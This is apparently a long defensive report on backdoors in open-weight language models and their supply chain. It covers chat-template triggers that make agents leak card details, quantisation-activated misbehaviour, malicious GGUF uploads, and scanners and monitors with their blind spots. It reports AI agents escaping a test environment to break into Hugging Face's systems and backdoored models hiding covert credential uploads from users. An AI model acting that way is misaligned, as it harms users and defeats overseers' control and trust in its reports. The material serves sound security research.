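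The experiment doesn't show that this would work on a real computer-use agent. All five models had fewer than 5 billion parameters, and none controlled a computer. The attacker also supplied the whole image, whereas an advertisement fills only part of a screenshot, which the runtime may shrink or compress before the model sees it. The image's shape alone made a difference. One text-reading model gave exactly "1337" for every receipt of fairly ordinary proportions but for only 55% of tall, narrow ones, though its other answers were wrong too.

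### Closed models and who could notice

Closed models can carry backdoors too. Their developers also collect text from the web, and Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about how the developer trains its model. A developer that buys traces or lets a teacher browse the web faces the same risk of poisoned fine-tuning data. An employee with write access could use a technique like Lazarus. But anyone can upload a modified copy of an open model and persuade people to run it, which a stranger cannot do with a closed model like Claude.

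A provider that trained its own closed model is well placed to notice a backdoor. It can search the training data for planted documents, compare the weights with earlier versions, and look for the same strange tool call across many customers. Its customers can examine only the answers they receive, so they depend on the provider to look for backdoors and tell them what it finds.

Anyone can compare a modified copy of an open-weight model with the original, run it as often as necessary and publish the results without the publisher's permission. This helps most when someone has edited a well-known model, because there is a clean original to compare. It helps less if the original developer trained on poisoned text, since there may be no clean version and the training data is usually secret. A small firm is unlikely to inspect the weights itself, so in practice it relies on someone else having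 examined the same file.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice a backdoor aimed at a single firm, whether the firm runs the model locally or uses a remote API. If the trigger is the firm's name, the bad tool call may appear only in that firm's sessions. An API provider that keeps logs might spot it. If the firm has a zero-retention contract or runs the model locally, its own records may be the only evidence.

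## How safe is the path from a model's publisher to the user's disk?

A downloaded model has often passed through several people's hands since training. Suppose the owner of the invoice agent picks a model with 9 billion parameters. The developer releases it at 16 bits per weight, or 18 GB, but the owner's graphics card has only 12 GB of memory. So the owner downloads a copy that a stranger has compressed to about 5 GB.

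Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release full-precision weights and that volunteers make most of the smaller files people run. Most of these smaller files use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and everything else the serving software needs into one file. In April 2026, Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories.

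The table shows what can go wrong at each stage.

| Stage | Who controls the files | What they can swap or add |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer | Anything |
| Fine-tuning | A stranger who adapts the model | New weights, a new chat template |
| Conversion and compression | A volunteer who makes the GGUF file | Altered weights, a new chat template, a program hidden in the file |
| Hosting | The publisher and the hub, or an intruder at either | Any file in the repository |
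| Download | Whoever now holds the account name | A different model under the same name |
| Loading | The user's serving software | Nothing new, but code planted earlier can now run |

Anyone in the first three rows can put a backdoor in the weights by training or editing them. The other files are usually easier to alter.

### Files that run code

A model repository usually contains the weights, a configuration file describing the model's structure, a tokenizer, and a chat template. Some repositories also include Python programs, because models with an unusual design need them.

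For years, developers commonly saved model weights in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. Some of the instructions can call functions, so whoever writes the file can make the program that loads it run any command. The attack happens before the model generates any text, and it works even if the weights in the file are sound.

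Safetensors is a newer format without this weakness. A safetensors file contains a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, and has nothing for the loader to execute. Hive Security, a security blog, advises extra scrutiny for any model that has no safetensors version. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, has also made pickles safer to load. Since version 2.6, it loads only weights and simple data by default and rejects a pickle that tries to call other functions.

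Neither change covers the Python programs in a repository. Loading a model with `trust_remote_code` turned on runs those programs, whatever format the weights are in. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog found on November 24, 2026. A new account had published a program for stealing credentials, disguised as a tuned version of Llama 3.2. The attacker had put the program in the repository's Python files and in two pickles, and had also tried to run code through the chat template.

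PyTorch blocks those pickles by default. The template attack fails in Hugging Face's transformers library, which runs templates in a sandbox, but it can work on servers that don't sandbox them.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no outside victims. The attacker was an AI agent that had published its own keys by testing the first model on its own machine.

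### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, that runs every time someone calls the model. It turns the conversation into the single stream of tokens that the model reads, and marks where the system prompt, the user's message and each reply begin. Templates need conditions and loops because they also insert tool descriptions and switch reasoning modes on or off.

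A malicious template can attack the computer or the model. In 2024, a researcher found that templates could run arbitrary code through llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python. The developers fixed this by sandboxing the templates. But a sandboxed template can still add a sentence to the model's instructions, because templates are meant to add text to the prompt.

Fogel and colleagues studied the second kind of attack, first in February 2026 with chatbots and then with agents. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m. The altered template, T′, checks whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase τ. If it does, the template puts the attacker's instruction π ahead of everything else:

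- T′(m) = π + T(m), if the latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the addition. It leaves the weights unchanged and takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The phrase alone and the altered template alone each changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were believable. For example, one model normally answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a priest, but with the trigger it answered "a doctor".

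In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's link. On average, models included it in 90% of answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a comment that a web page would not display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, so switching serving software does not prevent the attack.

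These models were mostly doing what their developers had trained them to do, which is to give the system prompt priority. Fogel and colleagues found that models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to exploit, but did not establish that one causes the other.

### Templates that hijack agents

The agent experiments resemble the invoice agent's situation. Fogel and colleagues altered the template of Qwen3-14B and used the model in a browser agent to buy two items from a mock shop. The attack was triggered when the latest message contained both "Card Number" and "CVV", so any ordinary checkout page would set it off. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase and reported success. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

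For the invoice agent, an attacker could use the labels on a bank's payment form in the same way. The attacker wouldn't need to know that the firm exists or send it an email.

The researchers also altered CodeScout-14B, a model for the programming agent OpenHands. When a developer asked the agent to make a web application "production ready", it did the work and also added a script from the attacker's server to the page. Its explanation didn't mention the script. Anyone who then opened the application ran the attacker's code, even if they had never used the model.

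These demonstrations involved only a few trials each, but larger tests gave similar results. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks involving banking, travel and office software, the altered template made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task 69% of the time and Mistral-8B 61%. Without the trigger, no model did so more than 0.8% of the time.

Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's task only 19% of the time. It often ran out of tokens while reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's request. Fogel and colleagues don't count this as a safety property because the model never refused the hidden instruction, but a model that concentrates on the user's request is still safer for that user.

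Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack. AgentDojo's defence marks content from emails and web pages as untrusted, but the template's instruction is in the system prompt, which the model is trained to follow. On a second benchmark, a warning to ignore injected instructions cut the attack's success with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but also stopped the model from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

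### Checking a template

Templates are readable text, so they are much easier to check than weights. An owner can extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this, but they consider it impractical at scale because many organisations have good reasons to change their templates. This matters less to a small firm with one model, where someone can read the few lines that differ.

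A hub could also have people review each distinct template once and hold back new ones until someone has read them. The 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which seems few enough to review by hand.

Fogel and colleagues instead propose an automated scanner to look for templates that check the user's message for a particular phrase and then add text to the system prompt, especially if that text contains web addresses or tells the model to hide something. The scanner would have caught both of the poisoned files they examined. An attacker could evade it by encoding the trigger or scattering the suspicious steps through the template.

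Hugging Face's scanners check for known malware, unsafe pickles and malformed model files. They flagged none of the poisoned models that the researchers uploaded. The researchers later removed the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running local models. Neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper appeared.

### Quantisation

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits. In a simple version, the converter chooses a step size s for a group of weights and stores each weight w as a whole number of steps:

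q = round(w / s)

The serving software then uses s × q in place of w. With a step size of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3.

Many different weights round to the same value, and an attacker can exploit this. They first train a model that misbehaves and work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. They then retrain the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The published model passes its tests, but rounding its weights restores the misbehavior.

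The most common GGUF formats choose their rounding steps in a more complicated way, and earlier attacks did not work on them. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) overcame this by using the difference between each original weight and its rounded value to decide how far the weight could move. They tested three models and nine types of GGUF quantisation.

| Behaviour after quantisation | Increase over full precision, in percentage points |
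|---|---|
| Writing insecure code | 88.7 |
| Inserting content chosen by the attacker | 85.0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 30.1 |

In this attack, the publisher of the full-precision weights is the dishonest party. Compressing the model activates the behaviour, even when an honest volunteer or the owner does it.

Users should test the file that the agent will use, because benchmark scores for the full-precision model are poor evidence about a compressed copy, even though they often appear on its download page. A compressed model that writes insecure code most of the time should be fairly easy to catch. Catching it would be harder if the attacker combined quantisation with a trigger, so that the compressed model misbehaved only occasionally.

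### How many malicious models are there?

The security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27, 2026.

Five in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000. Most repositories contain no GGUF files, so it is fairer to compare the five with the roughly 180,000 that did in April, which gives one in 36,000. At either rate, a person who picks a model at random is very unlikely to get one of the five.

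But people don't pick models at random. All five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning modified to refuse fewer requests. Major developers rarely publish such versions, so people who want one have to trust a stranger. Comparing the weights with those of the original model is also less useful here, because the advertised change alters them too.

Two of the five contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer. It was placed after the weights, in a part of the file that serving software never reads. One copy was compressed, which hid its signature from scanners. On November 26 the publisher changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The models had 1,946 downloads between them, but copies downloaded before then lack the command.

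The other three, with 482 downloads, targeted coding agents. When a user typed "What is", the template instructed any agent with shell access to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had described this attack nine months earlier. "What is" is such a common phrase that it would trigger the attack almost at once.

Five is a minimum, because a scan for suspicious templates and hidden programs would miss a backdoor in the weights. Not every download produced a victim, because some people never run what they download, and the commands do nothing unless a person or an agent executes them.

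In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine open model, and copied its description almost word for word. A Python file in the repository installed password-stealing software on Windows. The repository was downloaded about 244,000 times before it was removed, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026). Users often treat a high download count as a sign that others have checked a model, but this case shows that the count is not reliable evidence of safety.

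Some alarming malware totals have little to do with models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counts 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (web applications that the hub hosts for its users) that advertised fake game cheats. The campaign shows that criminals can publish there in bulk, but it targeted people looking for game cheats rather than people downloading models for agents.

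### Abandoned names

Programs usually request a model by its author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes or renames the account, someone else may be able to register the old account name and upload a different model at the same address. A program that still uses that address then downloads the new owner's files.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse. The victims chose the model long ago and their software keeps requesting it, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to try a new one. SecurityWeek explains that attackers can search for models whose owners have left. Cloud companies are exposed too, because their catalogues of ready-to-run models may point to accounts that no longer belong to the original authors. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but says it still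 threatens anyone who fetches models by name alone.

An owner can avoid this by pinning the download to a specific commit, a recorded version of the repository with its own identifier. A new repository under the old name would not contain that version, so the download would fail. Keeping a local copy also works. The invoice agent is exposed mainly when its owner reinstalls it or runs a setup script that downloads the model again.

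### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Pinning a version doesn't help if someone can alter files inside the hub before the user first downloads them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to look for solutions to the test. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off.

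According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained full control of at least one production server, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that they reached five customer datasets and a stored secret containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of credentials and keys.

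People who download models mainly need to know whether the agents altered any. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, but it does not explain how the company checked the model repositories. The lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the company's logs and stored hashes would have revealed a change.

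Hugging Face better explained how it checked its own software. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's report of July 27, says the published container images and packages matched their expected hashes. That is a strong test if the expected hashes came from a source the agents could not change.

The agents altered some repositories. OpenAI reports that they modified one private source repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which triggered the repository's automated tests. The change was never merged or released. This seems to contradict noze's summary, which says the review found no unauthorised commits or branches. *Plain English* reports more narrowly that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped, which is consistent with both accounts.

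The agents also put data, including private material they had copied, in public dataset repositories. Hugging Face's assurance about public datasets therefore cannot mean that the agents never wrote to any.

Someone who downloaded a model before July 11 can check it independently by downloading the same version again and comparing hashes. If the hashes match, the intrusion did not change the model. Someone who first downloaded it later needs a hash from another source, such as the developer.

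### Hashes and signatures

Hugging Face displays a hash next to each large file, which makes it easy to detect a damaged download. The hash offers less protection against an intruder, who may be able to change it along with the file. A hash published somewhere the intruder does not control is much more useful.

A digital signature can reveal whether an intruder at the hub has replaced a model's files. The publisher uses a private key to sign a list of the files' hashes, and the user checks the signature with a matching public key or a verified identity. The intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement files without access to the publisher's key or identity.

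The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released tools for signing models in 2025. A signature can cover every file in a model's folder, so replacing the chat template invalidates it just as replacing the weights does. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue this way. But most of the files that people run at home are unsigned. Fogel and colleagues report that volunteers redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of who has handled them.

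A developer's signature on a model's files stops being valid once a volunteer compresses them. The volunteer would have to sign the new file, and the user would then know who made it but not whether that person changed the template.

A valid signature shows who published a file but doesn't guarantee that the model behaves safely, since a developer can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. Users also have to know whose signature to expect. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it under their own account name, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid would have accepted it.

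Stolen credentials are another weakness. In the second LiteLLM compromise, the attacker published the malicious version 1.107.0 through the company's release process. If that process had signed releases automatically, the malicious version would have had a valid signature.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of which inputs and which program produced a file. For a GGUF file, the record could state that a particular version of llama.cpp made it from weights and a template with particular hashes. A user could then trace the compressed file back to the developer's release without having to trust the volunteer, as long as the build service that signed the record was secure and its operator was honest.

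Google introduced SLSA, a framework for such records, in 2021. It is established in ordinary software, but Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent that would guarantee the integrity of open-weight models' templates.

Until one exists, an owner with enough disk space can download the developer's safetensors files and convert them to GGUF at home, which takes far less computing power than training. The owner then no longer has to trust the volunteer, only the developer and the conversion software.

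Provenance cannot show that the inputs were safe. The attack in *Mind the Gap* would pass this check, because converting the published weights correctly produces the harmful file. Likewise, a training record might prove that a developer used a certain dataset, but not that the dataset was free of poisoned data.

### Fully open training

A few research groups publish the training data and code as well as the weights. EleutherAI did this with Pythia, and the Allen Institute for AI does it with OLMo. Both also release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This is close to what Gold asks for, but the publishers of most open-weight models, including the most capable ones, don't release the training data.

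If a model's training data is public, anyone can search it for planted documents. If someone discovers a suspicious trigger, researchers can find out where it came from and which other models trained on the same text. Finding planted documents without knowing the trigger is much harder, because they can be few and look ordinary.

Repeating the training is a stronger test in theory, but it costs too much for almost everyone who would want to check. It is also unlikely to give exactly the same weights. Computers round their results, and the order in which thousands of chips add numbers can vary, so small differences build up over a long run. A second model that behaves like the first is good evidence that the published recipe is real, but it doesn't prove that nobody edited the released weights afterwards.

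Checkpoints make that last possibility easier to investigate. Researchers can start from the last checkpoint before the release and repeat only the final stretch of training, which takes much less compute than starting over. If someone had rewritten a handful of neurons after training, as in the Lazarus attack, those neurons would probably differ from the repeated run far more than the rest of the model would.

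## Can a backdoor be detected before it acts?

The obvious way to check a model is to try it out. If a trigger appears in a fraction p of a tester's prompts, and the backdoor always fires when it does, then n independent tests reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger is a supplier's name that appears on one invoice in 100,000, running 200 old invoices through the agent would have a 0.2% chance of exposing the backdoor. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 invoices. If the trigger is a future date and every test uses today's date, no number of tests will expose the backdoor.

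A tester can raise p by guessing what the attacker chose. For example, the runtime usually supplies the date to the model, so a tester can enter a date from next year. Guessing gets much harder when the trigger combines conditions. If a name and an amount each appear in one test in 1,000, independently of each other, both appear in one test in a million.

Whether testing reveals a backdoor can depend on which tasks are tested. In a demonstration by the security company AISLE, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models to add an unwanted line of code whenever they repaired a file from the Linux kernel. The line only printed a message. All five models added it in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the 328 other tasks, which included code from other operating systems. A web developer might therefore never see this backdoor, even though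 a kernel developer could run into it on the first try. Searching for a trigger word wouldn't help either, because the models recognise kernel code from its file paths and style.

The tester also has to notice the bad action when it happens. Mada's models repaired the kernel files correctly, so a tester who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the result.

### SilentCall

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues acted as a dishonest publisher and then tested four ways of catching one. They started with two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and computer-generated conversations in which an assistant does software work by running shell commands.

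The experiment used two copies of each conversation. The clean copy had a date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and an extra command, alongside the legitimate one, to upload the computer's environment variables to an attacker's cloud storage. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include passwords and access keys. The storage address didn't exist.

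Fine-tuning on 3,181 conversations in both versions took about half an hour on four GPUs. The researchers produced six backdoored models, some with an additional round of reinforcement learning, and tested each on 1,000 new requests, once with a 2026 date and once with an earlier date. The models attempted the upload in at least 99.6% of the 2026 requests and at most 0.6% of the others. When a model attempted the upload, it also made the tool call the user wanted 95% to 97% of the time.

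None of the fine-tuned models' replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same command and its result into the unmodified models' history, over 90% of replies mentioned it. Fine-tuning alone taught the models to leave the upload out, without any reward for doing so. The poisoned conversations kept the assistant's original replies, which didn't mention the extra command, and the models learned to reply in the same way.

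The researchers also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data in 161 training runs on the smaller model. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. This fits Souly and colleagues' earlier finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. But 750 isn't a safe limit for other agents, since Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 examples for their customer-service backdoor.

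A backdoor is easier to find when poisoned training examples outnumber clean ones. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. Some of the rest fired on most ordinary requests, so a tester could have found them without knowing the trigger.

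### Four ways to catch it

For comparison, Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model of each size on the same conversations without the poisoned copies.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls | Caught every upload; flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| High-temperature probing | The weights, and a way to recognise a bad call | Flagged all six backdoored models and neither clean one |
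| Weight audit | The original model and the suspect's training recipe | Backdoored models had moved 1.46 to 2.20 times as far from the original as clean ones |
| Benchmarks | Standard tests and the training recipe | No reliable difference |

The runtime monitor checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier first rates the call as safe, worth a warning, or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone caught every upload but also marked 16.35% of legitimate calls as critical. Adding Qwen3.5-2B as the judge cut false alarms to 1.73%.

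The 100% detection rate is weak evidence about other attacks, because all 3,181 malicious calls in the test contained the same command. The monitor did recognise this command in many different conversations, even though it was not in the classifier's training data. But that data contained only shell commands, file operations and emails, which give the classifier no obvious basis for rating the typing of an account number as critical. The invoice agent's stolen payment would therefore probably never reach the judge.

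At this rate, an agent that makes 200 legitimate tool calls a day would set off about 3.5 false alarms a day, or about 1,260 a year. If a backdoor fired once that year, the owner would have to pick out the one real alarm among them, and might well dismiss it after dismissing hundreds of false ones.

Using OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the judge lowered the false alarm rate to 0.67%, but it runs remotely, so OpenAI would receive parts of the agent's conversations. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a smaller model, runs locally, but as the judge it approved two of the uploads that the classifier had flagged. In both cases the user had been asking about cloud storage credentials, so a command that copied credentials to cloud storage looked relevant.

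The monitor averaged about half a second per call in the test, where almost a third of the calls were malicious. In ordinary use, the classifier would send only about one call in six to the judge, cutting the average to roughly 0.2 seconds.

**High-temperature probing** makes the model's choices more random to see whether the backdoor fires without its trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, far above ordinary settings, the backdoored models attempted the upload in 2.1% to 4.1% of requests with no trigger. The clean models never attempted it in 12,000 trials at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

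When the upload appears in 2% of samples, about 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 300,000 for the rare trigger at the start of this section. The researchers used a stricter rule, which flags a model if the upload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 samples.

But the researchers recognised the upload by searching for a string they had put there themselves. A real defender would have to pick out an unknown malicious call among many odd ones, since models also make more mistakes at this temperature. The monitor's classifier might be able to do this, but the researchers didn't test it. An attacker could also train the model to leak less. Reinforcement learning reduced the leak from 3.0% to 2.1% in one version of the smaller model, and an attacker who expected this test could train specifically to reduce it further.

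**The weight audit** measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. For each block of weights, let F(x) be the share that are at most x in the original model, and G(x) the same share in the suspect. The audit calculates

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

and takes the largest D over all the blocks it measures. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this was 0.0410 with the backdoor and 0.0280 without it. Part of the gap arose because the poisoned dataset was twice as large and training on it took twice as many steps. After the same number of steps, the ratio between the two fell from 1.46 to 1.25, which is below the threshold of 1.3 that the researchers had suggested. A second measure, based on the model's internal activity, still separated the two.

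The audit seems the least useful of the three successful methods. The defender has to train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe, and a dishonest publisher can lie about it. The thresholds are also based on only one clean model of each size, so nobody knows how much the distances vary between clean training runs.

Benchmarks failed to reveal the backdoors because they average a model's behaviour over ordinary questions. Across 18 tests, the larger backdoored models scored within a point of the original. The smaller ones lost about six points, but the version fine-tuned without poisoned data lost even more, so fine-tuning caused the drop. On one safety test, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean version in almost every comparison. Good scores are therefore no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor.

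### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for a backdoor in a model's files without knowing the trigger or what it does. It relies on three observations about backdoored models:

- They tend to repeat the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger.
- A trigger changes how the model processes its input, and often makes the output much more predictable.
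- Damaged or partial copies of the trigger often work too.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that narrows its search for a backdoor's trigger by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then produces text resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects strings that recur in the results.

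It then puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

L = γA + δH + ζD

- A is the amount of attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly earlier tokens affect the processing of later ones. A model often processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which makes A small.
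- H is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable it is. A model choosing evenly among 100 words has an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6. If it puts 99% of the probability on one word and 1% on another, its entropy is about 0.06.
- D measures how likely the model still finds the answer it gave without the candidate. A low value means that the candidate changed the answer a lot.

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to suggest a backdoor.

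The third observation makes the search easier because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one very small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors. But tolerance for inexact triggers varies between models, and an attacker can reduce it by training the model on near misses, as Mada did with code from other operating systems.

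The Microsoft team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six in which the trigger made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Although none were flagged, the true rate could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms in a scan of Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories. A firm checking one model could tolerate a much higher rate.

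Microsoft lists several other limits. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and the team mainly tested fixed strings as triggers. Microsoft has not tried it on models that also process images, which matters for computer-use agents. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer cannot run it through an API.

The scanner also isn't ready to use on agents. Its search for a trigger doesn't depend on what harm the backdoor does, but its last step does. The team used one test for repeated sentences and another for flaws in code. To catch a backdoor like *SilentCall*, the scanner would need a test for unwanted tool calls. The signal would probably also be weaker, since most of the output would be the work the user requested.

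### When the model doesn't leak

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model reveals it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested this on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tested a similar leak probe on two backdoored versions of one Llama model. The version trained on poisoned data produced the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 attempts, but never the trigger. The version whose weights had been edited directly produced neither its trigger nor its planted output in 39 attempts. The test covered only one model of each kind, but the result makes sense because direct editing involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Lazarus, the neuron-editing technique, may escape a leak-based scanner for the same reason.

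Comparing the weights with a trusted original works better against direct edits. In one example from the same paper, an edit changed about 0.0002% of a model's weights and barely affected its predictions on eight ordinary prompts, but the altered rows stood out sharply from the rest. But the method also flagged a harmless fine-tuned model, whose largest anomaly was nearly the same size as that of the model trained on poisoned data.

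The paper's main scanner can work without an original model for comparison. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, places them in ordinary conversations, and checks the output for signs of dangerous actions, such as a request to run a program. It doesn't execute any of these requests. The paper reports tests on 22 models.

| | Judged backdoored | Judged suspicious | Judged clean |
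|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Every model the scanner flagged as backdoored here did have a backdoor, and the scanner could often show which token had produced which action. But it cleared none of the harmless models, so it cannot confirm that a download is safe. The rules were also refined on these same models, which makes the results look better than they might on new ones. And a scanner that tries mainly rare tokens would be unlikely to find a trigger made from a supplier's ordinary name.

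### Looking for a topic instead of a word

Some triggers are topics or situations, so there is no exact string to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for these triggers by comparing two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because it sees no examples of the trigger. The two models' activations should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

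The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. Across eight planted backdoors, the rankings scored from 0.40 to 0.85, while random orders averaged 0.17 to 0.31. Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one backdoor, and related prompts rose towards the top of the ranking even though the method had no information about the trigger.

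This method looks more promising than string searches for a trigger such as "an invoice from a bank". But some of the prompts have to be close to the trigger, and the researchers deliberately added a few groups of such prompts, arguing that any large collection would contain them. The method also gives the auditor only a ranked list of topics. Even a harmless model has some topic at the top of its list, so a person has to work out whether it means anything.

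Other work on internal activity relies on more information than most defenders have. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it, such as a particular year. They recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

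### Tests that need only text

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that doesn't require the weights. They gave the model an everyday prompt, such as a question about making coffee, and used its answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, possibly including the trigger.

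They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran 20 of these chains on each. Malicious output appeared in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times elicited malicious output in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Without fine-tuning, the six models produced two false alarms.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, in conversations that happened to mention surveillance. The backdoored version raised only one, also about surveillance. So the test didn't really distinguish the two versions, and four convincing detections out of six would be a fairer count.

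The backdoors were also unusually easy to trigger. Malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the triggers were plain requests such as "show my login credentials". A model trained mostly on such material will easily drift back to it. The *SilentCall* models were trained on equal amounts of clean and poisoned data, and their trigger was a date in the standing instructions, which a chain of user messages wouldn't change. The method takes few enough resources to be worth trying, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

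### A backdoor that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, so better tests cannot catch every backdoor.

Their most general construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. Let f be a clean model. The attacker builds a second model, f′, that checks whether its input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key:

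- f′(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if x contains a valid signature
- f′(x) = f(x), otherwise

A tester has to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no one can do that in a realistic amount of time, even with the clean model available for comparison. If each guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being valid, then by the formula at the start of this section, a 95% chance of finding the backdoor would take about 10³⁹ tests. Seeing the backdoor fire once wouldn't help much, because the tester still couldn't sign a different input.

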